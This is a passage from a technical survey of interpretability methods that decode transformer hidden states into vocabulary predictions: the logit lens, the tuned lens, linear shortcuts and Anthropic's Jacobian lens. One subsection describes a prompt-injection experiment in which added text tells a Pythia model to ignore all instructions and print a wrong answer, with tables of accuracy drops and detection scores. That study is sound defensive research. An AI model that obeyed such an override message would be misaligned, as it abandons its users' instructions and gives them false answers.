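The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". In later layers, the top tokens tended to be words of the right type or register, and then better guesses, though some positions skipped a phase. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer's top token was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", but later layers gave the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token changed from "million" to a comma. Both were wrong, since the GPT-3 abstract continues with "billion".

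In most cases the distribution was close to the final one well before the last layer, and the token the model ultimately ranked first already ranked high by the middle of the network. One exception was a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last layers, even though the words before it were an exact repeat. In a text that kept repeating itself, the pattern appeared only in readings from the upper half of the network.

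nostalgebraist was most surprised by how quickly the input token disappeared, having expected a gradual change from input-like to output-like readings. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so at h_0 the lens puts almost all probability on the token the model has just received, but this was no longer true after the first layer. Measured by KL divergence, the distribution after that layer was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than the distribution at h_0 was.

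A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence isn't a distance and depends on which distribution comes first. The order matters a great deal here because the reading at h_0 gives nearly zero probability to every token but one, which makes KL(p_L ‖ p_0) enormous whatever the first layer does. In the other direction, KL(p_0 ‖ p_l) is roughly −ln of the probability that layer l gives the input token. When nostalgebraist plotted this version, the jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands afterwards, not the tens of thousands, and the first "plasma" in the repeated phrase stayed unusually high. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the abstract weren't well preserved, although the guess should also cover them.

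Another comment under the post pointed to a paper from a few months earlier that had applied essentially the same technique to BERT.

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, and CTRL, a model from Salesforce. The notebook also looked separately at what attention and MLPs contribute. On GPT-Neo the plain lens extracted nothing useful, according to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. nostalgebraist therefore tried a variant that runs the model's last layer on h_l before decoding:

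p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

where F_L(h) is what the last layer adds when it receives h. The variant helped only partly. In the example that Belrose and colleagues show for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the readings made no sense before layer 21 of 32.

### Why it works at all

The lens could fail completely on a network with the same outputs as GPT-2. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could rotate its input before doing anything else. This would lose no information, but W_U would work only on the last hidden state.

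Residual connections make a change of coordinates between layers unlikely. A layer that adds nothing leaves the coordinates unchanged, but to rotate them by R, a layer has to learn to add (R − I)h in addition to its other output. A second reason nostalgebraist gives is weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty is smaller when a change is spread over many layers. One step of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten steps of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 in total. Small steps in fixed coordinates should make the partial sums move smoothly towards the final one.

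Belrose and colleagues add an argument from the loss. If Loss(h) is the loss from decoding h directly with the final classifier, then to first order

Loss(h_L) ≈ Loss(h_l) + Σ_j F_j · ∂Loss/∂h_j

where the sum runs over the remaining layers and F_j is what layer j adds. Training can lower the total by pointing each F_j against the gradient. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the cosine between the two was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. It never exceeded 0.05 in size, which sounds negligible, but random vectors of that dimension rarely get beyond 0.0006. Each layer does push towards a better prediction, then, though most of what it adds points elsewhere.

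They also deleted layers of the same model one at a time. Deleting the first layer ruined the model's predictions, but deleting any other barely affected them. If neighbouring layers used different coordinates, deleting a layer would have given the next one input it couldn't use. This is good evidence that adjacent layers share a vector space, but weaker evidence that layers 5 and 30 do, since small changes can add up over 25 layers.

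### Single components and single weights

The same multiplication works on any vector with as many components as the hidden state. If c is the output of an attention head, an MLP or a whole layer, then

W_U c / s

gives its contribution to every logit at once, where s is the divisor computed from the full hidden state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this for the update Δh_l that one layer makes. It is direct logit attribution over the whole vocabulary, and the highest entries are the tokens the component promotes most. Normalizing c by itself would hide the size of the contribution, because a tiny update would come out as long as a large one.

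One can even decode weights without running the model. For an MLP neuron with output vector w_out, W_U w_out ranks the tokens it promotes in any prompt (or suppresses, when its activation is negative). The neuron with w_out = (0, 1, 0) in the earlier example scores 0 for "Paris" and 1 for both "Rome" and "the". Whole matrices work too, as *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* showed in 2022. For an attention head, the number

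w_b · W_O W_V e_a

where e_a is the embedding of token a, measures how much attending to a raises the logit of b. GPT-2 small has about 2.5 billion such pairs for each head. The calculation ignores everything that earlier layers have added to e_a, so it fits the first layers best.

In 2022, Geva and colleagues used neuron readings to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. According to Belrose and colleagues, Geva's team had an automatic service rate the toxicity of each neuron's list of top 30 tokens, then raised the activation of some neurons whose lists scored low. Belrose and colleagues found that most of these low-scoring neurons were neutral, with lists containing words like "the" and "and", so they instead switched off the neurons with the most toxic lists. In OPT-125M, a small Meta model, switching off 20 neurons lowered the toxicity measure from 0.50 to 0.43 and hardly changed the quality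 of the model's predictions. The same edit had no significant effect on four other small models.

A list of related words can arise by chance, so it needs a baseline. Belrose and colleagues scored each list by how similar its tokens were in a separate word-embedding model, then repeated the test with shuffled weights. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, the output vectors of MLP neurons scored 0.080 on average, compared with 0.069 for shuffled ones. The main output directions of attention heads scored 0.116, compared with 0.070. A minority of directions accounted for the higher scores, and most were no more coherent than chance. Preliminary scores for larger models were poor.

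The lists are also biased toward very frequent and very rare tokens. When McCormick (2025) compared every MLP neuron in a model with the vocabulary, these were often the closest matches, and he filtered them out. We would expect something like this from how training moves the rows of W_U. If the rows of rare tokens share a direction, any weight vector with a component along it will match them all.

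### Where the readings go wrong

The model's real logits depend on what the later layers add:

z = W_U · norm(h_l + F_{l+1} + … + F_L)

The lens sets all the later terms to zero, but these terms often don't average to zero over many prompts, so the lens's predictions are biased. Suppose the last layer always adds (0, 2, 0), so that the final state (3, 1, 0) was (3, −1, 0) before that layer. Applied to this earlier state, the lens gives "the" a probability of 1.9%, compared with 4.6% in the final output. It will underestimate the probability of "the" on other prompts too.

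Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's distribution over a large body of text and comparing it with the average final distribution. For most layers of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits, so a typical token's average probability was off by a factor of 16 or more. The divergence between the average outputs of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models was only 0.0068 bits.

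A bias of this size undermines the common description of lens readings as an "evolution of belief", a phrase that *Agentic Large Language Models* uses. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction. Anyone who knew the lens's bias could bet against its readings and win on average, as Belrose and colleagues point out. Adding a learned constant to h_l, as the tuned lens does, removes much of the problem.

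Readings can also mislead because normalization removes the hidden state's length. The hidden states (0.3, 0.1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) produce identical readings, but the same update can affect them differently. If a later layer adds (0, 1, 0), the first becomes (0.3, 1.1, 0) and its top token changes to "Rome", while the second becomes (3, 2, 0) and its top token remains "Paris". We can therefore tell little from a confident reading of a short early hidden state about how easily later layers can overturn it.

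The coordinates that hold a piece of information can also change between layers. Suppose the hidden state before the last layer is (0, 1, 3), and the last layer adds (3, 0, −3), which moves the 3 from the third component to the first. All the evidence for "Paris" is present before the last layer, but every row of W_U has a zero in the third component, so the lens gives "Paris" a logit of zero. Belrose and colleagues found signs of such drift in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. The covariances of its hidden states were less similar the further apart the layers were, often with a sharp change at the last layer. Such drift is presumably why running GPT-Neo's last layer before decoding helped somewhat.

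A few dimensions with very large values can distort a reading even when nothing else is wrong. If the third component of (3, 1, 0) were 30 until the last layer removed it, the divisor would grow from 1.83 to 17.4, and the probabilities would flatten to 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. If the row for "the" also had a small weight of 0.5 on that component, "the" would become the most probable token. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, two such dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from that layer on.

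The logit lens also failed on BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, where it often ranked the *input* token first in more than half the layers. Tied embeddings make this more likely, but they can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 also has them and its input token is no longer ranked first after the first layer.

Lastly, some of what a hidden state represents has no token. The lens can only return vocabulary entries, so a four-token name appears at best as its first token, which other words may share. Abstract concepts are even harder to decode. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer whose MLP units combine detectors with values between 0 and 1, so one can check what a unit responds to separately from what its output decodes to. Most detectors were selective, but only about half decoded to a recognizable category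 of words. The rest included those for abstract concepts, which became decodable only in the final layers. These proportions may differ in ordinary models.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The lens still gives sensible readings in the late layers of current models, but how early those readings begin varies from model to model. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested it on two models that take speech as input. For Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed steadily towards 100% from layer 21. For Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19, then rose sharply at layer 21 to almost 100%. The zeros are equally consistent with the earlier layers containing no relevant information and with those layers representing it in different coordinates, so a researcher can't tell which is true from the lens alone.

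Many researchers now account for this limit in their methods. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. It treats a visible token as a sign that the information can be decoded, not as proof that the model uses it. Oskin describes the lens's failure in the middle layers as well documented. In his own model, a learned correction for each layer revealed the computation behind a prediction several layers before the raw lens did.

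*Silent Dissent* (2026) guards against several of the problems. It searches the hidden states of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for traces of particular entities, using both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the average effect of the later layers. Most names take several tokens, so it checks the first token of each informative word, skipping generic words such as "University", and keeps the best rank. A rank in the top 100, out of vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, counts as a hit. It then subtracts the hit rate of an unrelated control entity, so a lens gains little by favouring common tokens.

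## The tuned lens and other learned translations between layers

The logit lens is inaccurate when the later layers' average contribution isn't zero, or when they use different coordinates from the layer being read. Belrose and colleagues trained a small correction for each layer to deal with both problems, and called the method the tuned lens.

### A translator for each layer

The correction has two parts. A constant vector b_l stands in for what the later layers add on average, and a d × d matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer:

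p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_l, b_l) a translator. Training the translator leaves the model's final normalization and W_U unchanged. If A_l is the identity matrix and b_l is zero, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The translator can easily repair two failures from the three-token example. If the last layer always adds (0, 2, 0), the translator can add the same vector, turning (3, −1, 0) into (3, 1, 0). If the last layer moves a value from the third component to the first, the translator's matrix can swap those components, turning (0, 1, 3) into (3, 1, 0). In both cases the lens then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.715, the same as the model's output. The matrix can also shrink a component with very large values before normalization.

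Keeping W_U fixed makes the translators fairly small. In GPT-2 small, each translator has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 parameters, while giving each layer its own unembedding matrix would take 38.6 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding matrix also took many more steps and often ended with worse predictions.

Their code doesn't store A_l itself. As *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) notes, it writes the translated state as

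h' = h + (W h + b)

so that A_l = I + W. Training starts from the logit lens, and weight decay keeps pulling the translator back towards it. One can also undo the translation with h = (I + W)⁻¹(h' − b), provided the inverse exists. In that case the translator itself discards no information.

### Training on the model's own output

The translators learn to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's:

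E[KL(p_L ‖ p_l)]

The actual next token doesn't appear in this formula. If the model wrongly favours "Rome", the translator gets a lower loss for favouring "Rome" too. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a decoder trained on correct answers may learn to work them out by itself. A correct reading at layer 10 could then reflect what the decoder has learned instead of what the model has. Training on the model's output doesn't reward a translator for being more accurate than the model.

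The choice matters in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which tested Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models on sequences from an artificial random process. The ideal prediction for such a process is known exactly. Readings from a tuned lens came closest to it in the early to middle layers, and the later layers moved the output slightly away. A lens trained on the ideal predictions could have produced good early readings by learning the process itself, but this one had only the model's poorer output to learn from. (An affine map might still smooth out some of the output's errors, so the early readings could look a little better than they should.)

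Belrose and colleagues trained the translators on part of the validation set from the model's own pretraining where they could get it, and otherwise on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A full set of translators took less than an hour to train on a machine with eight Nvidia A40 GPUs.

### Accuracy and transfer

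Belrose and colleagues measured the perplexity of the readings on 16.4 million tokens per model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on the true next token, so lower is better. In the Pythia models and the related GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity curves varied less between models. In the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, it produced sensible words at much earlier layers than the logit lens and removed most of that lens's bias.

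Training guarantees some improvement over the logit lens, because it starts from the logit lens and directly rewards agreement with the model's output. The size of the improvement is more informative, because one affine map per layer wouldn't recover much of the prediction if middle layers encoded their information in a form that only later layers could decode.

Translators also work on layers they weren't trained for. Belrose and colleagues applied each translator for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model to every other layer and measured how much the loss rose. The increase was small for neighbouring layers and larger where the covariances of the hidden states were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the increase and the similarity). The loss also rose more when a translator trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the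 opposite case.

Fine-tuning changes the coordinates only slightly. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own W_U. On general web text, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

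The recipe relies on residual connections, not attention, so *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) could apply it to recurrent language models. It works less well on images. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators on about 1.15 million of the positions where language models receive pieces of an image. The share of interpretable readings was 1.8 percentage points higher than with the logit lens for one pairing of language model and image encoder, and lower for the other three. In one of those three, the readings improved in the early layers but got worse by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. A likely reason is that the translators learn to match the model's final distributions, which may not be worth matching at image positions because models usually get no training on what to predict there.

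*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports another failure. Its translator could only rescale and shift each component separately, and was trained on squared error. It produced slightly fewer readable results in four of six models. This seems a weaker negative result than a failure with a full matrix would be, though the paper calls it stronger. A translator that can't mix components can't repair a change of coordinates that mixes them.

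### Detecting prompt injection

A prompt injection is text meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Belrose and colleagues suspected that such text would affect how the readings change from layer to layer. They gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore all instructions and print a randomly chosen wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer at every layer. They then tested whether two standard outlier detectors, fitted only on normal prompts, could flag the attacks.

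The table shows results for one of the detectors, the local outlier factor. The score is the chance that the detector rates an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The baseline measures how far a hidden state from the middle layer lies from those of normal prompts, without decoding it.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden-state baseline | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
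|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens beats the logit lens on most tasks, but it beats the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, so detecting these attacks didn't require translating hidden states into predictions over the vocabulary. The experiment also didn't include normal prompts with a harmless sentence added, so the detectors may have responded partly to the extra text.

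### Reading a layer or predicting the output

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a translator trained to match the final output may learn to perform some of the later layers' computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that the tuned lens mainly shows what the model is likely to predict and may hide intermediate steps. It cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

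Suppose the prompt is "The capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower is". A middle layer might represent "France", with later layers looking up the capital. In the training text, that representation often comes before a final output of "Paris", so the translator can learn to map one to the other. It then outputs "Paris" at a layer where the model has only computed "France".

The documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the accompanying software from FAR and EleutherAI, describes a reading as "the best prediction that can be made" from a layer. Training optimizes for something close to this, but only among predictions made by an affine map. However, the model need not have made a prediction just because someone can make it from a hidden state. An image classifier might detect edges in its first layers, eyes in the middle and faces near the end. Decoders trained on each layer would name the object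 more accurately at later layers, even though no early layer contained a guess at it. Steadily improving readings are therefore weak evidence that a model starts with a rough prediction and refines it.

Belrose and colleagues' results on weights add to this concern. When they decoded the attention heads of a small Pythia model with the tuned lens instead of the logit lens, the similarity score of the token lists rose from 0.116 to 0.167, but the score for shuffled weights also rose, from 0.070 to 0.116. Shuffled weights therefore scored as high with the tuned lens as real weights did with the logit lens. For the output vectors of neurons, the tuned lens gave 0.163 for real weights and 0.153 for shuffled ones. A list of related words from a tuned lens thus needs to be compared with a baseline, such as shuffled weights, decoded with the same lens.

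### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. A trained decoder can rely on features that merely accompany the right answer and that the model itself ignores, so they tested whether the directions the tuned lens depends on also matter to the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, starts by measuring the influence of a direction. For a unit vector v, let h̄ be the average hidden state at the layer and replace h by

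h' = h + ((h̄ − h) · v) v

This sets the component along v to its average and leaves the rest alone. The average is safer than zero, because the model may depend on a component being far from zero in every prompt. If f is the lens, the influence of v is

σ(v) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(h'))]

The procedure then has three steps:

1. Search for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Search for the next most influential direction among those perpendicular to all the directions found so far, and repeat.
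3. Erase each direction from the model's real hidden states, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the final output changes.

At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. However, even directions that hardly influenced the lens had some influence on the model, changing its output by at least 0.002 bits.

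In a second test, Belrose and colleagues checked whether an intervention on a layer changes the lens's prediction and the model's final output in the same way. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, they replaced the values along each layer's ten most influential directions with values from a different text. They then compared the changes in log probability in the lens and the final output, giving little weight to rare tokens. The changes agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and better in later layers than in earlier ones.

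These tests are good evidence against accidental features, at least in the small models where Belrose and colleagues ran them. They don't answer the objection about skipped steps, because a translator that skips a step also relies on something the model uses. For the hidden state (0, 1, 3), the translator that swaps the first and third components is the same whether the 3 means "Paris" in different coordinates or "France", which the last layer converts into "Paris". If the third component is zero on average, erasing it leaves (0, 1, 0). The probability of "Paris" then falls from 0.715 to 0.081 in both the lens and the model, so causal basis extraction would give a perfect score whichever meaning the 3 has.

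The translator's form limits how much of the later layers' computation it can replace. It works on one position at a time, so it can't use information that later attention heads bring in from other positions. The only nonlinear steps after it are the final normalization and softmax. It can learn a long list of associations, such as countries and their capitals, but it can do little calculation in which the effect of one component depends on another. A tuned-lens reading of "Paris" is therefore fairly good evidence that the hidden state contains enough information to determine the answer, but much weaker evidence that the model has already determined it.

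### Linear shortcuts

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar method at the same time. They fit a matrix that predicts the hidden state at any later layer m from the one at layer l, by ordinary linear regression:

minimize Σ |A h_l − h_m|²

The target is a hidden state, so the method can connect two middle layers as well as a middle layer and the last. It also takes less compute than training on KL divergence. But squared error counts all directions equally, which is a weakness for reading predictions. In the three-token example, the predicted hidden states (3, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 0) both miss the true (3, 1, 0) by 1. The first gives "Paris" a probability of 0.701, close to the correct 0.715, while the second gives it only 0.567.

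Yom Din and colleagues fitted the matrices on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, taking one random position from each. In the 48-layer GPT-2, a shortcut from an early layer to the last gave the model's top token 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the shortcut gave that token over 20 percentage points more often than decoding the state unchanged. In the first ten layers of BERT, decoding the unchanged state almost never gave the right token.

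The shortcuts can also save computation. If a shortcut's prediction is confident enough, the model can stop at that layer and output the shortcut's top token. At 95% agreement with the full model, this saved 3.3 of 24 layers in a smaller GPT-2, while stopping early without the matrices saved 1.4. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) reduces the computation needed for the map itself by passing the hidden state through a bottleneck 1% as wide, which would be 16 numbers for the largest GPT-2.

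### Tokens further ahead

A hidden state may also contain information about tokens after the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) looked for this information in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New" and then "York", and the question is whether "York" can be recovered from the hidden state at "in".

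Future Lens first trained linear maps from a single hidden state to the final-layer hidden state one position later, and decoded the result with the model's own head. At the best layer, this predicted the token after next correctly 29% of the time. The paper also transplanted the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as a request to say more about something, and let the model continue. Hand-written prompts did worse than the linear map, but a prompt of ten trained vectors reached 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only counts of token pairs. Accuracy with the trained prompt peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last.

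Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are presumably easier than average. The transplant run also receives the token in between, here "New", and processes it with the model's remaining layers. The result therefore shows that the hidden state helps the model reach "York", but not necessarily that the hidden state already contains "York". The linear map is the stricter test because it receives only the hidden state. Accuracy also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when the model gave that token a probability below 30% to 95% when the probability was above 90%.

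### A decoder the model already has

Some models come with a trained decoder for hidden states that aren't final. Huginn-3.5B is a depth-recurrent transformer, which means that it runs the same layers repeatedly. Text passes through two opening blocks, then through four recurrent blocks (R1 to R4) as many times as the user chooses, and finally through two closing blocks called the coda. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, define the coda lens as

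p_i = softmax(W_U · norm(C(norm(s_i))))

where s_i is the hidden state after the i-th block and C is the coda. This needs no new training, and resembles nostalgebraist's variant for GPT-Neo, which kept the last layer.

Lu and colleagues ran Huginn on short arithmetic questions, with 16 passes through the recurrent blocks. After R4, the logit lens gave words like "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After R1, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". In normal use the coda receives only the output of R4, so it should decode R4 well. The words it gives for R1 can mislead, because they look like a sensible stage in answering a question, and someone who used only the coda lens would not see that the same hidden state also decodes to digits.

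## The Jacobian lens

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can give the model's answer at a layer where the model has computed only a step towards it. In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, which isn't trained to predict anything, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small change in a layer's hidden state would change the final hidden states, average the result over many texts, and decode it with the model's own W_U.

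### An average of derivatives

The derivative of a function of one variable is the rate at which the output changes with the input. A function that turns d numbers into d numbers has d² such rates, one for each pair of an output component and an input component. The matrix of these rates is the Jacobian. If F stands for everything the remaining layers do and J is its Jacobian at h, then for a small change δ

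F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + J δ

Attention lets the hidden state at position t influence later positions too, so there is a separate Jacobian for every pair of positions t and t' ≥ t. The Jacobian lens averages them all:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t]

The average runs over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t. It gives one d × d matrix per layer, which stays the same whatever prompt the lens is later used on. The reading is

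p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

When J_l = I, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens, which *U-Space* (2026) describes as implicitly treating the layers after l as the identity.

In the three-token example, if the last layer always moves the third component into the first, the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). It turns (0, 1, 3) into (3, 1, 0), the correct final state. But if the last layer always adds (0, 2, 0), the derivative of that constant is zero and J_l = I, so the Jacobian lens has the same bias as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term to correct this.

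To compute J_l, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data. Each sequence takes one forward pass and then one backward pass for every component of the final hidden state. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main model, they took the derivatives of the penultimate layer's hidden state instead of the last layer's, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Their code sums over the later positions instead of averaging, as *REVEAL* (2026) explains. For sequences of equal length T, this multiplies the average over all pairs by (T + 1)/2, or 64.5 for 128 tokens. The final normalization removes this factor, so the readings don't change.

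Each token now has its own direction at each layer. With the gain folded into W_U, the logit of token v is

z_v = (w_v J_l) · h_l / s

where s is the divisor computed from J_l h_l. The vector w_v J_l is the token's lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define lens vectors as the rows of W_U J_l, while *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the gain. Anyone who ranks tokens by their dot products with h_l needs to include it, or the order may differ from the lens's own.

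### Why average, and why not regress?

Consider the earlier prompt "The capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower is". Suppose that a middle layer represents France by the value u of one component, which is 3 in the tenth of all prompts that concern France and 0 in the rest. Later layers leave u in place, where W_U decodes it as "France". They also contain a neuron that adds 3 · max(0, u − 1) to another component, which W_U decodes as "Paris". Leaving out normalization, these are the scores when u = 3:

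| Method | "France" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3 | 0 |
| Jacobian of this prompt alone | 3 | 9 |
| Jacobian averaged over all prompts | 3 | 0.9 |
| Linear regression over all prompts | 3 | 6 |
| Model's final output | 3 | 6 |

In this prompt, u is 3 and the neuron is active. Each extra unit of u adds 3 to "Paris", so the prompt's own Jacobian gives a score of 3 × 3 = 9. In nine prompts out of ten, the neuron is off and its derivative is zero, so the average rate is 0.3 and the score is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Regression fits a line through the two cases that occur, (0, 0) and (3, 6), so it reproduces the model's output of 6.

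Gurnee and colleagues average Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the particular use it makes of the concept in that prompt. Averaging keeps mostly the general tendency. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains how this method differs from regression in a review that Anthropic invited and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Regression estimates what the final layer usually contains when the model represents basketball, including everything that later layers work out from it. A derivative measures which words the model would become more likely to output if "basketball" were increased by an amount too small to switch on further computation.

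Nanda's argument holds for neurons that are off, but a derivative still passes through any neuron that is on. In the example, if more than a third of the prompts concerned France, the averaged Jacobian would also rank "Paris" first. Averaging protects against this when most specialized steps are inactive in most of the texts.

There is even a case where the two methods agree exactly. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ, Stein's lemma says that for a differentiable function g

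E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope from least-squares regression. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses an identity of this kind to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-Gaussian hidden states and nonlinear layers make the two differ. The component u is far from Gaussian, since it is zero in most prompts and large in a few.

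Other positions also make the Jacobian differ from a regression. Suppose the final hidden state is A h_t + B h_s, where h_s belongs to an earlier position. The derivative with respect to h_t is A. Regression on h_t alone gives A + BC, where C is the matrix that best predicts h_s from h_t. The BC term reflects information that comes from h_s rather than from h_t. This happens even if all the variables are Gaussian.

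### The three lenses compared

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the model's predicted output. The sets cover multi-hop facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. They counted a word as recovered at k if it appeared among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of recovered words against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the word first would score 1.

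The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop facts and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the position tested was a full stop or a line break.

The test excludes words the model is about to output, which a tuned lens is trained to find, so it suits the Jacobian lens. The ranking reversed when the task was to match the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this mismatch desirable, but it also means that the probabilities and entropy of a Jacobian-lens reading don't measure the model's confidence in its next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026) repeats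 this warning when it applies the lens to dangerous requests.

Comparing the lenses by intervention depends less on how one scores a list of words. On the multi-hop tasks, Gurnee and colleagues removed the component of the hidden state along each lens's direction for the unspoken word. The output changed about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, for the Jacobian lens as for either of the other lenses. Swapping one unspoken word for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the final answer more often, at three model sizes.

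One multi-hop prompt shows the typical pattern in Sonnet 4.5. Layers are numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but returned fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" ranked lower in some layers.

In the first third of the network, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens there because of a learned constant that doesn't depend on the prompt. Its linear part was close to the identity, and without the constant its readings were nearly the same as the logit lens's. The weight decay in the standard training recipe may encourage this. From about layer 62 the logit lens increasingly agreed with the Jacobian lens, and in the last few layers all three converged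 on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice.

### Which choices matter

The lens needs little data. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 1,000, and with only 10 the lens recovered unspoken words better than the other two lenses did. More prompts brought modest gains. The results did not change much when they used the median instead of the mean, left out the first few tokens of each sequence, or restricted the kind of text.

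They also tried freezing the attention patterns. A change in h_l can alter both which positions a later head attends to and what it copies, and the frozen version keeps only the effect on what it copies. Freezing the patterns could increase the causal effect of the lens vectors on the output.

One variant counts only the effect on the present position, t' = t. Gurnee and colleagues describe their qualitative results as robust to all these choices. Nanda interprets the same measurements differently. Because present-only versions do only slightly better than the logit lens, he attributes most of the Jacobian lens's improvement to counting later tokens. His example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as they process his name, when "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. A lens that measures only effects on the next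 token is therefore unlikely to detect "basketball" at that point.

If Nanda is right, the Jacobian lens does better in these tests mainly because it covers later outputs as well as the present one, not because it translates coordinates better. However, he also reports a remark by Gurnee and colleagues that even the present-only version looks better than the logit lens in the late-middle layers. The scores may hide any such improvement because they count a word found at any layer, and a word that is hard to decode in the middle layers may still be present in later ones, where the logit lens works well.

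### Splitting a hidden state into lens vectors

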